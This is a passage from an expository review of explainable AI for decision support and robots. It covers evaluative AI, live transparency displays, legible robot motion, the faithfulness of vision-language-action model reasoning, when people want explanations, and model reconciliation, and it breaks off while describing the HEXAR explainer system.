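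Miller thinks the recommendation itself causes much of the problem. People tend to fixate on an answer once they have seen it, and an explanation that justifies it does little to help them consider another. Even contrastive explanations, which Miller's earlier work did much to promote, mostly give reasons why the AI's choice is better than the alternatives.

In Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", the user considers a possible decision and the system supplies the evidence for and against it. The system need not recommend anything. A loan officer inclined to refuse an application would see that the missed payments and debt support refusal, while the income counts against it. The officer could then consider approval in the same way. Miller argues that this fits how experts work, since they tend to think of a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence for and against each one.

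Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using a measure called weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight that a fact e gives to a hypothesis h is

weight = log [ P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false) ]

Suppose 30% of borrowers who default had two missed payments when they applied, compared with 10% of those who repay. Using natural logarithms, the two missed payments have a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of default. If 40% of defaulters and 60% of repayers have the applicant's income level, its weight is about −0.4, which counts against default. If the two facts are independent, their weights add up to 0.7, so together they double the odds of default.

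If 10% of all borrowers default, evidence that doubles the odds of default raises them from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of about 18%. A loan officer who saw only the evidence might conclude that this applicant would probably default, so the display should also show how common default is.

In Le's experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this approach than with a recommendation and its explanation, or with an explanation alone. They also relied on the AI less. Underreliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation, as also seems to have happened with Buçinca's forcing designs, but in Le's experiments accuracy improved overall. These results are encouraging, although Miller was one of the researchers and other groups need to repeat the test.

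Removing the recommendation may be an important part of the method. When Bansal's group earlier showed people evidence for two answers along with a recommendation, accuracy did not improve significantly. However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether removing it matters. A direct test would be to show everyone the same evidence and give only half of them the recommendation.

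It is also unclear whether people would accept the extra work. When Miller described the two kinds of adviser to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred the one that gives its opinion and defends it. But the advisers were hypothetical friends, and Buçinca's participants found the forcing designs more complex than advice that appeared immediately. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes that people have time to consider, which would exclude those of an officer with 100 applications to review by the end of the day.

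## Showing what a robot is doing as it acts

A visitor who meets a delivery robot in a hospital corridor has only a few seconds to understand what it is doing, whereas a loan officer who doubts a model's recommendation can put the application aside and study the explanation. The robot also keeps choosing new actions, each of which depends on how the last one turned out, while the loan model produces one output per application. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) point out in *Improving Robot Transparency* that complex control software in a complex environment produces behavior that doesn't repeat exactly. An explanation of one action may be out of date before anyone has read it, and may not apply the next time a similar situation arises.

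Robots also communicate through their bodies. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that a robot "can not not communicate", because people find meaning in whatever it does. A robot that stops to save its battery may look as if it is waiting for someone to move. If a robot has a head and eyes, people may assume it can hold a conversation.

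People near a robot may never have chosen to use it. Wortham and colleagues, who were interested in such unplanned encounters, argue that dialogue doesn't suit all of them because it takes time and attention. Bystanders can also affect what the robot does. If a pedestrian misjudges which way a robot is about to turn, both may move to the same side, and the robot then has to react. People sometimes want a spoken reason afterwards, but much of the research concerns signals they can understand while the robot is moving.

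### A live display of the robot's goals

The Bath group's robot, R5, is a cheap tracked vehicle that searches an area for people. Its designers wrote its plan by hand as six "drives", each a goal with a priority and a condition that activates it.

| Drive, highest priority first | Condition | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Priority rises over time; R5 must be near an obstacle | Shuts down for a while to save the battery |
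| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops and signals for help |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving without scanning | Scans ahead |
| Detect Human | A heat sensor reacts near an obstacle, some distance from the last person found | Moves and flashes lights to get the person to walk in front of it |
| Emergency Avoid | Corner sensors detect something close | Reverses and turns |
| Roam | R5 is not asleep | Drives around, steering past obstacles |

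Suppose R5 is roaming and comes up to someone sitting on the floor. Its heat sensor detects the person, and because Detect Human outranks Roam, the lights start to flash. If the tracks then jam, Protect Motors outranks both and stops the robot.

The planner, the program that makes these choices, sends a message whenever part of the plan starts, is still in progress, succeeds, fails or causes an error, and whenever it checks a sensor. R5 transmits these messages over Wi-Fi to a server, and a display program called ABOD3 uses them to highlight each part of the plan as it runs. The researchers hid the lower levels of the plan and showed mainly the six drives.

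The display is faithful in that its content comes from the program that selects the action, whereas LIME has to estimate afterwards what mattered. But the display gives little reason for an action beyond the name of the drive. If a warm radiator set off Detect Human, viewers would see the drive light up and might think a person was nearby.

Wortham and colleagues first tested the display on video with 45 people. One group watched about five minutes of R5 moving around a pen with a researcher, and the other watched the same film with the display added. Participants then described in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy without knowing which group it came from. In a second experiment, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes,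 with the screen on for some periods and off for others.

| | Video only | Video with display | Live robot only | Live robot with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of mental model (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

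Accuracy improved significantly both on video (p = 0.0065) and live (p = 0.0013), a large improvement given that nobody explained the diagram to the viewers. The video and live scores may not be directly comparable, though. The researchers dropped an ambiguous question about why the robot stops from the video scores but included a reworded version in the live experiment, which should have raised the maximum live score to 8.

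Some of the improvement may have come from the labels, since the screen showed the words "Detect Human" and one of the questions asked what the robot was trying to do. A printed list of the six drives might also have helped, but neither experiment included one. To show that the live highlighting matters, researchers would need a group that saw the same labels without it.

Even with the display, the average viewer of the video earned little more than half the points. Many people still credited R5 with abilities it didn't have. One participant with a science or technology degree wondered whether it was making a 3D map and was "going to throw something into the bucket". Others thought it was looking for certain colours or studying a picture on the wall. Without an accurate model, people apparently explained the robot's behaviour using whatever was in the pen and what they already knew about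 robots.

The researchers had expected that seeing how R5 worked would make people less likely to describe it in human terms. In the video experiment, the display instead made viewers more likely to say that the robot was thinking, although this result was only just significant (p = 0.050) and the difference in the live experiment was not significant. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people think moving around a room is easy and were surprised by how many decisions it took. Ratings of the robot's intelligence did not change significantly in either experiment.

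### Voices, phones and lights

A screen doesn't help someone who is looking elsewhere, and many robots have no room for one. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had R5 announce its choice of behavior aloud instead. Observers' understanding improved significantly, by about as much as with the display, and the speech had no significant effect on their emotional response. Speech can reach people who can't see the robot, but it has to leave out more than a screen does, because R5 can change drives faster than it can name them.

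Augmented reality, which overlays graphics on a view of the real world, puts the display next to the robot. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) built a phone app that does this for R5. The user draws a rectangle around the robot on the camera image, and the app tracks the robot and lists its drives beside it in order of priority, highlighting the active ones. Tapping a drive reveals the steps below it. The app hides low-level technical data unless the user asks for them.

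In a study of 45 people, those with the app rated R5 as more alive (3.27 against 2.39 out of 5), livelier (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). Of the 20 app users who answered, 17 said they would trust such a robot in their home, compared with 11 of 20 people without the app. The app did not make people more likely to say that R5 was thinking. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which group had the app, but the tables consistently label the group that gave the higher ratings as the one with the app.

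Rotsidis and colleagues also conclude that the app improved understanding, but they only quote a selection of answers, whereas the earlier experiments scored people's descriptions of the robot. The researchers suggest that app users trusted R5 at home because they could see that it had no recording equipment. Yet one app user described the robot as "occasionally taking pictures", the same mistake that someone without the app made. It is hard to count more trust as a benefit if some people still misunderstand what the robot does.

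*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) cites a study in which people worked faster and more accurately when a headset displayed the robot's planned arm movements than when they used ordinary 2D displays. The paper itself deals with what people don't know about the limits of a robot's vision. A person who hands a tool to a robot from the side may not realise that the tool is outside the camera's view, and a display of the robot's goals wouldn't reveal this.

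Bystanders usually have neither a headset nor the right app, so robots in public places rely on lights and sounds. Schreiter and colleagues compared two ways for a wheeled robot to communicate. In one version, a strip of LEDs on the base signalled five messages by colour and rhythm. In the other, a small humanoid robot riding on the base gestured, turned its head and in most cases spoke. The researchers showed videos to 100 people online, then repeated the test with 139 visitors at a museum in Munich. People found the humanoid's messages clearer and more intuitive than the lights. All the signals were harder to interpret in the museum, especially the lights, and people were less confident about their meaning.

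It is not surprising that speech was clearer than the unfamiliar light signals. The same pulsing red meant both "error" and "my path is blocked", while the humanoid said "Error, something went wrong", which is nearly the wording of the correct answer on the questionnaire. The drop between the online and museum results is more informative, because it means a signal that works on video may be much less clear in person. The drop probably understates the problem, since the museum visitors stood in an enclosed area and knew they were there to interpret the robot. The researchers recommend lights for simple states, such as a fault, and a combination of signals for what the robot is about to do.

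### Plans, forces and summaries

A display can present a robot's plan, its sensor readings or both. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared these options using a robot that opens medicine bottles, some with safety caps. The researchers derived two components from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. An action grammar contains the possible sequences of steps and how likely each one is. For example, a push often comes before a twist. A force model uses readings from the robot's gripper to predict what a human demonstrator would do next. The robot combines the two and takes the action most likely to open the bottle. In 31 attempts at each of five bottles, the combination did significantly better than either component alone.

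The 150 participants, split into five groups, all watched two videos. The robot opened a bottle in one and failed to open the same bottle in the other. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw live panels, which showed one group the robot's plan, another the forces on its gripper in shades from green to red, and the third both. The last group read a short summary after each video, for example that the key actions were pushing and twisting the cap three times each.

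Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they trusted the robot to be able to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without any explanation and repeatedly predicted the next action from eight options. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

| Shown with the videos | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48% |
| Plan | 81.9 | 64% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54% |
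| Plan and forces | 82.6 | 64% |
| Text summary afterwards | 70.1 | 59% |

The plan panel, with or without force readings, raised trust significantly more than the videos alone or the text summary did. Force readings alone made no significant difference to trust or prediction. The text summary did not raise trust, but people who read it predicted the robot's actions significantly better than people who saw only the videos. Their predictions were not significantly worse than those of people who saw the plan.

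Prediction fits better as a test of understanding than as a second measure of trust, which is how Edmonds and colleagues treat it. If so, the summary taught people something about the robot without making them trust it more. The trust ratings also don't show whose trust was better placed, since everyone had seen one success and one failure. The evidence about prediction is stronger than the evidence about trust, because only the two plan panels' advantage in prediction over the videos alone would remain significant after a strict correction for the ten possible comparisons between groups.

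The text came after the video and mentioned only a few key actions, while the plan panel showed every step as it happened, so this result doesn't prove that pictures work better than words. The researchers acknowledge both differences. Live captions naming each step might have done as well as the panel. Timing does seem to matter in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, a study by Nair, Rossi and Rossi of a robot that folds and moves clothes. They recruited 85 people and excluded some in a quality check. Short explanations in real time scored highest for transparency, followed by detailed explanations when the robot changed its plan.

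The force panel's poor result is a problem for anyone who wants explanations to be complete. Viewers preferred the plan, which they could follow, but a panel that shows only the plan omits part of what determined the robot's actions. The force model was especially important for the bottle whose cap had to be pinched. A designer might translate the forces into words, such as "cap still locked", but the experiment didn't test this.

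### Movement that reveals the goal

A robot can also convey its goal by how it moves, without a screen or a voice. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that earlier researchers had often treated as the same. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

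Moving predictably can conflict with making the goal obvious early. If two cups stand close together, reaching straight for the right-hand one is predictable, but for much of the movement the robot's hand could be heading for either. Swinging out to the right first is less efficient but makes the goal obvious sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for how an observer might infer the goal. The observer expects the robot to be efficient, so a goal is more likely if the movement so far has been an efficient way to reach it:

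P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

P(G) is how likely goal G seemed before the robot moved. C is the cost of the path so far, for example its length. V(S, G) is the lowest cost of getting from the start S to the goal, and V(Q, G) is the lowest cost from the current position Q. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. C is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, leaving how much closer the robot has come to each goal.

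Suppose the two cups are 40 cm in front of the hand, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right. Both are 50 cm from the hand, and the observer initially considers them equally likely targets. The table shows what the observer infers after the hand has moved 10 cm. The cost is distance, measured in units of 10 cm.

| First 10 cm of movement | Distance left to right-hand cup | Distance left to left-hand cup | Probability of right-hand cup |
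|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right-hand cup | 40.0 cm | 48.2 cm | 69% |
| Sideways to the right | 44.7 cm | 56.6 cm | 77% |

The sideways movement leaves the hand farther from its target than a direct path would, but takes it away from the alternative. To score a whole path, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal over time, giving more weight to the early part. A program starts with the direct path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise this score. This produces exaggerated movements, which animators use for the same purpose, even though the program contains no instruction to exaggerate.

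Some of the 432 people recruited for an online test watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects, and stopped the video once they knew which one. On a score that combined speed and correctness, the legible path averaged 6.75 and the predictable path 5.73, a significant but small difference. Random guessing would score 2.5.

Other participants rated how well each path matched their expectations. For HERB, the path meant to be predictable matched them no better than the legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, each described a different path. One thought its hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. These differences are a problem for the formula, which depends on what the observer considers efficient.

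Exaggerating a motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, Dragan and Srinivasa let the dot stray further and further from the direct path. Legibility improved at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the first half of the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the first half of a moderate one, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. They therefore limit how inefficient a path can be.

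In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came towards them. The robot's destination is usually obvious in a hallway, but walkers need to know which side it will pass on. Each participant met five versions of the robot. One made its destination clear, one signalled a randomly chosen passing side, two signalled a side and adapted it to the walker, and one had no legibility component.

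Participants rated the version that signalled its destination the least competent, at 4.62 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.75 and 5.66 for the two adaptive versions and 5.05 for the one without legibility. They also changed speed more abruptly around it than around the robots that signalled a side. The direct route to the end of a hallway is the clearest signal of the destination, so this robot largely drove straight at people, and some complained that it "ignored my location".

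The adaptive robots also gave way to the walker's apparent preference, so people may have rated them highly for yielding as much as for signaling clearly. The robot whose side was chosen at random partly separates these effects. People rated it no more competent than the robot without legibility, but they walked more smoothly around it. None of the versions significantly changed how well people said they could tell where the robot wanted to go, perhaps because "where" suggests a destination.

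Goyal and colleagues also allow for distraction. They divide the costs in the observer's formula by a number λ, which is larger for more distracted people. With λ = 2 instead of 1, the 77% in the cup example falls to 64%. In a second study, another 45 people met the robot while distracted. Legible motion still helped them walk smoothly, but their ratings of the robot didn't consistently reflect this. People may respond to a movement without noticing that they learned anything from it.

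Legible motion can also reveal a robot's mistakes about its user. In shared control, a person steers a robot arm while the robot infers what the person wants and helps. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that moves in a way that makes the inferred goal clear. Users can then let go of the controls sooner if the robot has guessed correctly, or correct it if it hasn't. The method reduced users' effort by 47% in simulation and by 27% on a physical robot.

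Newer systems learn legible movement from examples instead of calculating it from a cost function. They use diffusion models, which produce a movement by refining random noise step by step. The first such method, Legibility Diffuser, is designed to produce the most legible movement in the demonstrations. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), it does this regardless of how ambiguous the scene is, which wastes effort if there is only one cup on the table. That paper's method lets the robot move in either a legible or a predictable style, while *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the degree of expressiveness adjustable.

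### Displays for robots that learn their behavior

The Bath display works because people wrote R5's plan and named its parts. Many recent robots instead run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models have no named parts to highlight, such as R5's Roam drive, so researchers have to find or create something to display.

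One option is to train the model to describe its next step, as Wulff and colleagues did with their robot arm. They divided the possible movements along each axis into small ranges and gave each range its own symbol in the model's vocabulary, so the model can produce the description and the symbols for the movement in a single output. It learned both from about 23,000 recorded tasks with nearly 400,000 captions.

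The sentence can influence the movement only if it comes first, as with a language model's account of its own answer. But the movements were slightly closer to the expert's when the symbols for the movement came first. In one comparison, producing a sentence as well as a movement raised the cosine similarity between the model's direction and the expert's from 0.01 to 0.16, which is still a weak match. Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence may not describe the movement, and they did not test the sentences on people.

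Other models write out several steps of reasoning before they act. *Do What You Say* (2025) reports that most task failures in one such model happened because the part that generates movements didn't carry out the written plan. In those cases, a bystander who read the plan would be misled about what the robot was going to do, even though the plan was sensible.

A model can also drive well while giving bad reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studied a driving model before and after training that rewarded accurate driving. An annotator judged the model's reasoning in 200 scenes. The planned paths often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse, so the link between reasoning and driving quality was weak and inconclusive.

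Foutter and colleagues then trained a second model to check whether the reasoning matches the scene, whether each step follows from the last, and whether the movement fits the reasoning. Using its scores as a reward made the reasoning more consistent. However, they note that a model could pass every check and still produce its movement through a different process. A more direct test is to change the scene. If a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane when researchers remove the tree from the image. On edited images of rare situations, their model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading alternative.

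In at least one robot model, the written reasoning affects what the robot does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave a simulated robot a corrupted instruction, which lowered its success rate, and then replaced its reasoning with the text it had produced for the correct instruction. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. Wrong text likewise made the robot behave wrongly. The test used tasks in which only the instruction determines the goal, so the text might matter less where the camera image makes the goal obvious. A designer who wants to show a robot's reasoning on a screen would have to run this kind of test on that robot's model.

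A learned system can display visual predictions as well as text. *From Video to Control* (2026) surveys systems that first predict something visual, such as a short video of the task, an image of the next subgoal or the paths that points on an object will follow. A separate controller then turns this prediction into movements. A person could see from the predicted image that the robot is about to put a cup on the wrong shelf. The image has an advantage over a caption written alongside the action because it is part of the process that produces the action, but the controller may still fail to follow it.

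Researchers can also estimate a robot's state and next movement from its network's internal activity. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did this with simple linear models and found usable information in every model and dataset tested. These estimates could drive a live display without requiring the robot to write anything. But they are quantities such as how far the arm will move along one axis, and Edmonds's participants gained little from raw force readings. A display useful to bystanders would have to translate the numbers into a goal, such as "reaching for the cup", and someone would have to check that the translation was right.

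## Robots that answer questions about their behaviour

A live display shows only what its designers chose in advance, and it can't help someone who was in another room. Suppose a hospital delivery robot brings medicine to a ward late because it took a longer route, and a nurse wonders why it was late. The robot first has to recognise that the nurse wants an explanation, which is hard if the nurse only frowns at the clock and doesn't ask. Then it has to find the cause of the detour in its records, choose how much to report, put that into words and deliver the explanation while it is still useful. *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* gives a similar list of steps and adds that the robot should make sure the person has understood.

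A lender can skip the first step by sending a letter of explanation with every refusal, but a robot acts too often to explain everything it does.

### When people want an explanation

For *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people 16 videos of robots and asked how, if at all, the robot should communicate afterwards. The videos covered errors, inability, uncertainty, breaches of social norms, suboptimal behavior, unforeseen circumstances and ordinary success. They included a robot with a broken wrist and one that successfully tells a joke, according to the study's data page, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*. Explaining why the robot had acted as it did was among the two highest-rated responses in every kind of situation except ordinary success. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations.

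A gesture doesn't seem to replace an explanation. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. They didn't know that the cup was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how much the robot's movements revealed about the cause and whether it shook its head. People wanted an explanation in every version. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they also wanted to know why it had disobeyed.

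In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) found that people were more likely to want an explanation when a robot's behaviour surprised them more. They gave 33 people from universities written scenes about a kitchen robot. In one, the user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, leaving the cups on the table. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% interval 1.9 to 5.6).

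If the equation was fitted to the raw ratings, someone who wasn't surprised at all had about a 42% chance of wanting an explanation, and someone in the middle of the scale had about an 89% chance. A robot that explained only surprising actions would still leave some people without an explanation they wanted. The analysis covered 120 responses from the 33 people and seems to have treated them as independent, which would make the interval too narrow.

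A robot can't tell from a person's face exactly how surprised they are, so Wang and colleagues have it keep a list, for each action, of the actions a user would expect next. If the robot is about to do something that isn't on the list, it explains the action beforehand and adds it to the list. For example, it explains itself the first time it opens the dishwasher before fetching the cups, but not the next time. Each user can have a separate list. The method needs little computation, but it assumes that a user never needs the same explanation twice, and that a pair of actions that was unsurprising in one situation will be unsurprising later in a different one.

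### What people ask

For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework and asked them to write down questions they would want the robot to be able to answer. The 1,893 questions fell into 12 categories. Questions about details of what the robot had done made up 21.4%, those about its capabilities 12.6% and those about assessments of its performance 10.7%. Participants also rated the importance of each of their own questions. They rated questions about how the robot would handle difficult hypothetical situations, and how it makes sure it is acting correctly, highest. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories.

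This appears to contradict the earlier video study and *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey that calls why-questions probably the most difficult and most important kind. But in most of the earlier study's situations something went wrong, and participants chose among responses to that event. The videos for the question dataset came mainly from company and laboratory demonstrations in which the robot folds the clothes or packs the lunchbox as intended. Only a few of the written reports included a failure, such as a broken plate. People who have just watched a robot succeed have little reason to ask why it did so, and more reason to ask what it would do if a toddler got in its way. The ranking shows that "why" is only part of what owners want to know, but it doesn't show that they can do without it after an accident.

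People who described themselves as novices asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done or what state the room was in. More experienced people asked more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions. A robot can answer a factual question such as "Did you clean the kitchen?" from a record of its past actions. That record doesn't cover hypothetical situations, so to answer "What would you do if the plate were cracked?", the robot would have to run its planner on the imagined case or consult a description of its own limits.

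### Reporting beliefs and goals

The oldest way to explain why a robot did something is to report the belief and goal behind the action, as people do with each other. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a method by Maaike Harbers and colleagues that does this for "belief-desire-intention" agents, which are programs that store their beliefs, goals and adopted plans. A log keeps the earlier states, and when someone asks about an action, an algorithm searches the log for the beliefs and goals that led to it. The same action can be explained by a belief, as in "The boy opened the window because he believed someone was outside", or by a goal, as in "because he wanted to see who was outside".

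Each plan in the kitchen robot's library has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. For example, the trigger might be the order to load the cups, the condition might be that the gripper is empty, and the steps might be to open the dishwasher, fetch the cups and put them in. The robot adopts the plan when the trigger occurs and the robot's stored beliefs satisfy the condition. To explain why the robot is opening the dishwasher, the program moves up from that action to the plan it belongs to, then to any larger plans, collecting the conditions that matter for this step.

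Wang and colleagues asked their participants to rate six kinds of content for usefulness. The example sentences here are invented.

| Content | Example | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Key circumstances | "I can't open the dishwasher while holding cups, so I'm opening it first." | 4.38 |
| Key circumstances and a redundant action | The same, plus "Then I'll drive to the table." | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | "The dishwasher is closed, the cups are on the table, my gripper is empty…" | 3.88 |
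| Many current intentions | "I'm going to open the dishwasher, fetch the cups, load them…" | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | "I'm clearing up the kitchen." | 1.59 |
| The action | "I'm opening the dishwasher." | 1.53 |

The two lowest-rated explanations did badly because they contained nothing new to the user, who had given the order and could see the robot opening the door. A flatmate who came in after the order might find the goal the most useful sentence of the six, so the low rating isn't a reason to avoid reporting goals to bystanders. The participants rated usefulness from a text and a still picture, and nobody tested whether they could predict the robot's next move.

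An explanation that cites a robot's stored beliefs and goals is faithful as long as they actually select the action. It is useful even when a belief is wrong, because a user who hears "I thought the dishwasher was closed" learns that the fault lies in the robot's perception. A robot that runs on a single neural network has no such store of beliefs and goals, and a program that attributes beliefs to it would be guessing.

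Miller's case for modelling machine explanations on human ones depends on people expecting the same kind of explanation from both. Kopecka and Such tested this in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), using pictures of three robots. In a standard database of human-likeness, a wheeled robot with a single arm scores about 10 out of 100, the small humanoid Nao scores 46, and Nadine, which resembles a woman, scores 97. Each of 180 people saw one robot and wrote the explanations they would expect from it for ten household actions.

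The expected explanations referred to mental capacities in 64% of cases for the wheeled robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation between these references and human-likeness was significant but weak (0.176). People were more likely to mention sensors or scanning when the robot looked like a machine.

The percentages are high partly because of how Kopecka and Such coded the answers. They counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as a reference to desire, though neither sentence mentions a mind and similar sentences could explain what a thermostat does. Still, the study supports the view that people expect reasons in terms of circumstances and aims, whatever the robot looks like. It gives less support to another part of Miller's account, since only two of the 1,800 answers explicitly mentioned an alternative that the robot had rejected.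 That may be because people leave the alternative unstated, as Miller says, or because the prompt asked only why the robot did what it did. Kopecka and Such also point out that the explanation people expect may not be the one they would prefer or find useful.

### Correcting the person's picture of the world

A robot can report its beliefs accurately and still be unhelpful if it omits the fact the listener lacks. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argued that earlier planning systems gave a "soliloquy", explaining themselves in terms of their own model of the task. People find a plan puzzling when their model differs from the robot's. The robot should therefore explain its plan by giving the smallest correction to the person's model that makes the plan look best.

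Write Mᴿ for the robot's model, which covers the current situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. Mᴴ is the person's version of it. The robot has a plan π\* that is the cheapest possible in Mᴿ, but the person knows, or thinks they know, a cheaper one. An explanation is a set of corrections, all of them true in Mᴿ, that turns Mᴴ into an updated model M̂. It is complete if

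C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

Here C(π\*, M̂) is the cost of the robot's plan in the updated model, and C\*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The "minimally complete explanation" is the complete explanation with the fewest corrections.

Return to the delivery robot, which took a 70-metre detour to the ward. Cost is distance, and the nurse is wrong about three things.

| Route | Length | What the nurse thinks | What the robot's model contains |
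|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 40 m | Open | Blocked by scaffolding |
| Side corridor | 60 m | Locked, with a level floor | Unlocked, with a step the robot can't climb |
| Detour | 70 m | Open | Open |

The nurse believes the side corridor is locked. In the nurse's model, the main corridor is therefore the best route, with a score of 40 against 70 for the detour (lower is better). Once the nurse learns that scaffolding blocks the main corridor, the detour becomes the best remaining route. The minimal explanation is therefore "The main corridor is blocked."

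Another true fact could undo this explanation. If a colleague mentions that the side corridor is unlocked, the nurse will again think that the robot wasted time, because that route is 10 metres shorter. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation "monotonic" if no further true correction can undo it. A monotonic explanation here needs two corrections, the scaffolding and the step. Listing all three differences would also work but includes one the nurse doesn't need. Listing only the differences that concern actions in the robot's own plan would fail, because the nurse is already right about the detour.

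To find the smallest set of corrections, a program starts from the person's model and tries corrections one at a time, then in pairs and so on, replanning after each attempt until the robot's plan is optimal. In the researchers' example, a Fetch robot tucks in its arm before driving, which looks pointless to anyone who doesn't know that it might otherwise topple over. The single correction is that driving requires a tucked arm.

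A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), links the two conditions to Miller's findings. Requiring the plan to beat every alternative makes the explanation contrastive, and keeping the corrections few makes it selective. But *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people may not value explanations of the same size equally. If scaffolding and a wet floor each closed the main corridor, either fact alone would meet both conditions, but the nurse might care only about the scaffolding because it will be there until next week.

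The method makes demanding assumptions. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot already has the person's model, in the same formal language as its own, and that the person can plan as well as the robot. They measured how fast the program finds explanations but did not test the explanations on people. The method also treats the robot's model as correct. If workers removed the scaffolding an hour ago and the robot didn't know, it would persuade the nurse to give up a true belief. The paper allows the person to dispute the correction and update the robot's model instead, but *Explainable Autonomous Robots* describes revising the robot's own knowledge while it explains as a difficult open problem.

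Another approach lets the person name the alternative, so the robot doesn't have to guess what they think. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the planner adds that alternative as a constraint, plans again and compares the results. If the nurse asks, "Why didn't you use the main corridor?", the planner would look for the best plan that goes that way. It might find none, or it might find that the robot would have had to wait 20 minutes for workers to move the scaffolding. This approach suits people who know what to ask, while model reconciliation is better suited to a robot that has to explain itself before anyone asks.

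### Language models reading the logs

Formal models of this kind cover only part of what most robots do. But a language model can use almost any record, including error messages, sensor summaries and the robot's plan, to answer questions in ordinary sentences. Wachowiak and Coles's group describe a system by David Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues that stores a robot's logs in a searchable database, retrieves the entries related to a question and has a language model summarise them.

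The answer can misstate the cause in several ways. If the robot never recorded the cause, the model may supply a likely one. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares this to confabulation, in which people sincerely give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. If the log contains the cause among thousands of irrelevant lines, the model may pick the wrong line, or report the real cause and add a false one.

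Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, measured how often this happens. Their robot, a wheeled TIAGo with an arm, worked in a studio apartment. It could drive, speak, ask people for help and recommend a pizza, and a planner turned requests into sequences of these skills. HEXAR gives each of the five parts its own explainer:

- a language model that sees the request, the plan and the status of each skill
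- a language model that sees filtered navigation logs and a list of typical faults
- a causal model that produces counterfactuals about asking for help
- LIME, for the ingredients behind a pizza recommendation
- a fixed template, for speech that runs out of time

When someone asks a question, a selector checks whether the plan was invalid or a skill failed. If either is true, it calls the corresponding explainer. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

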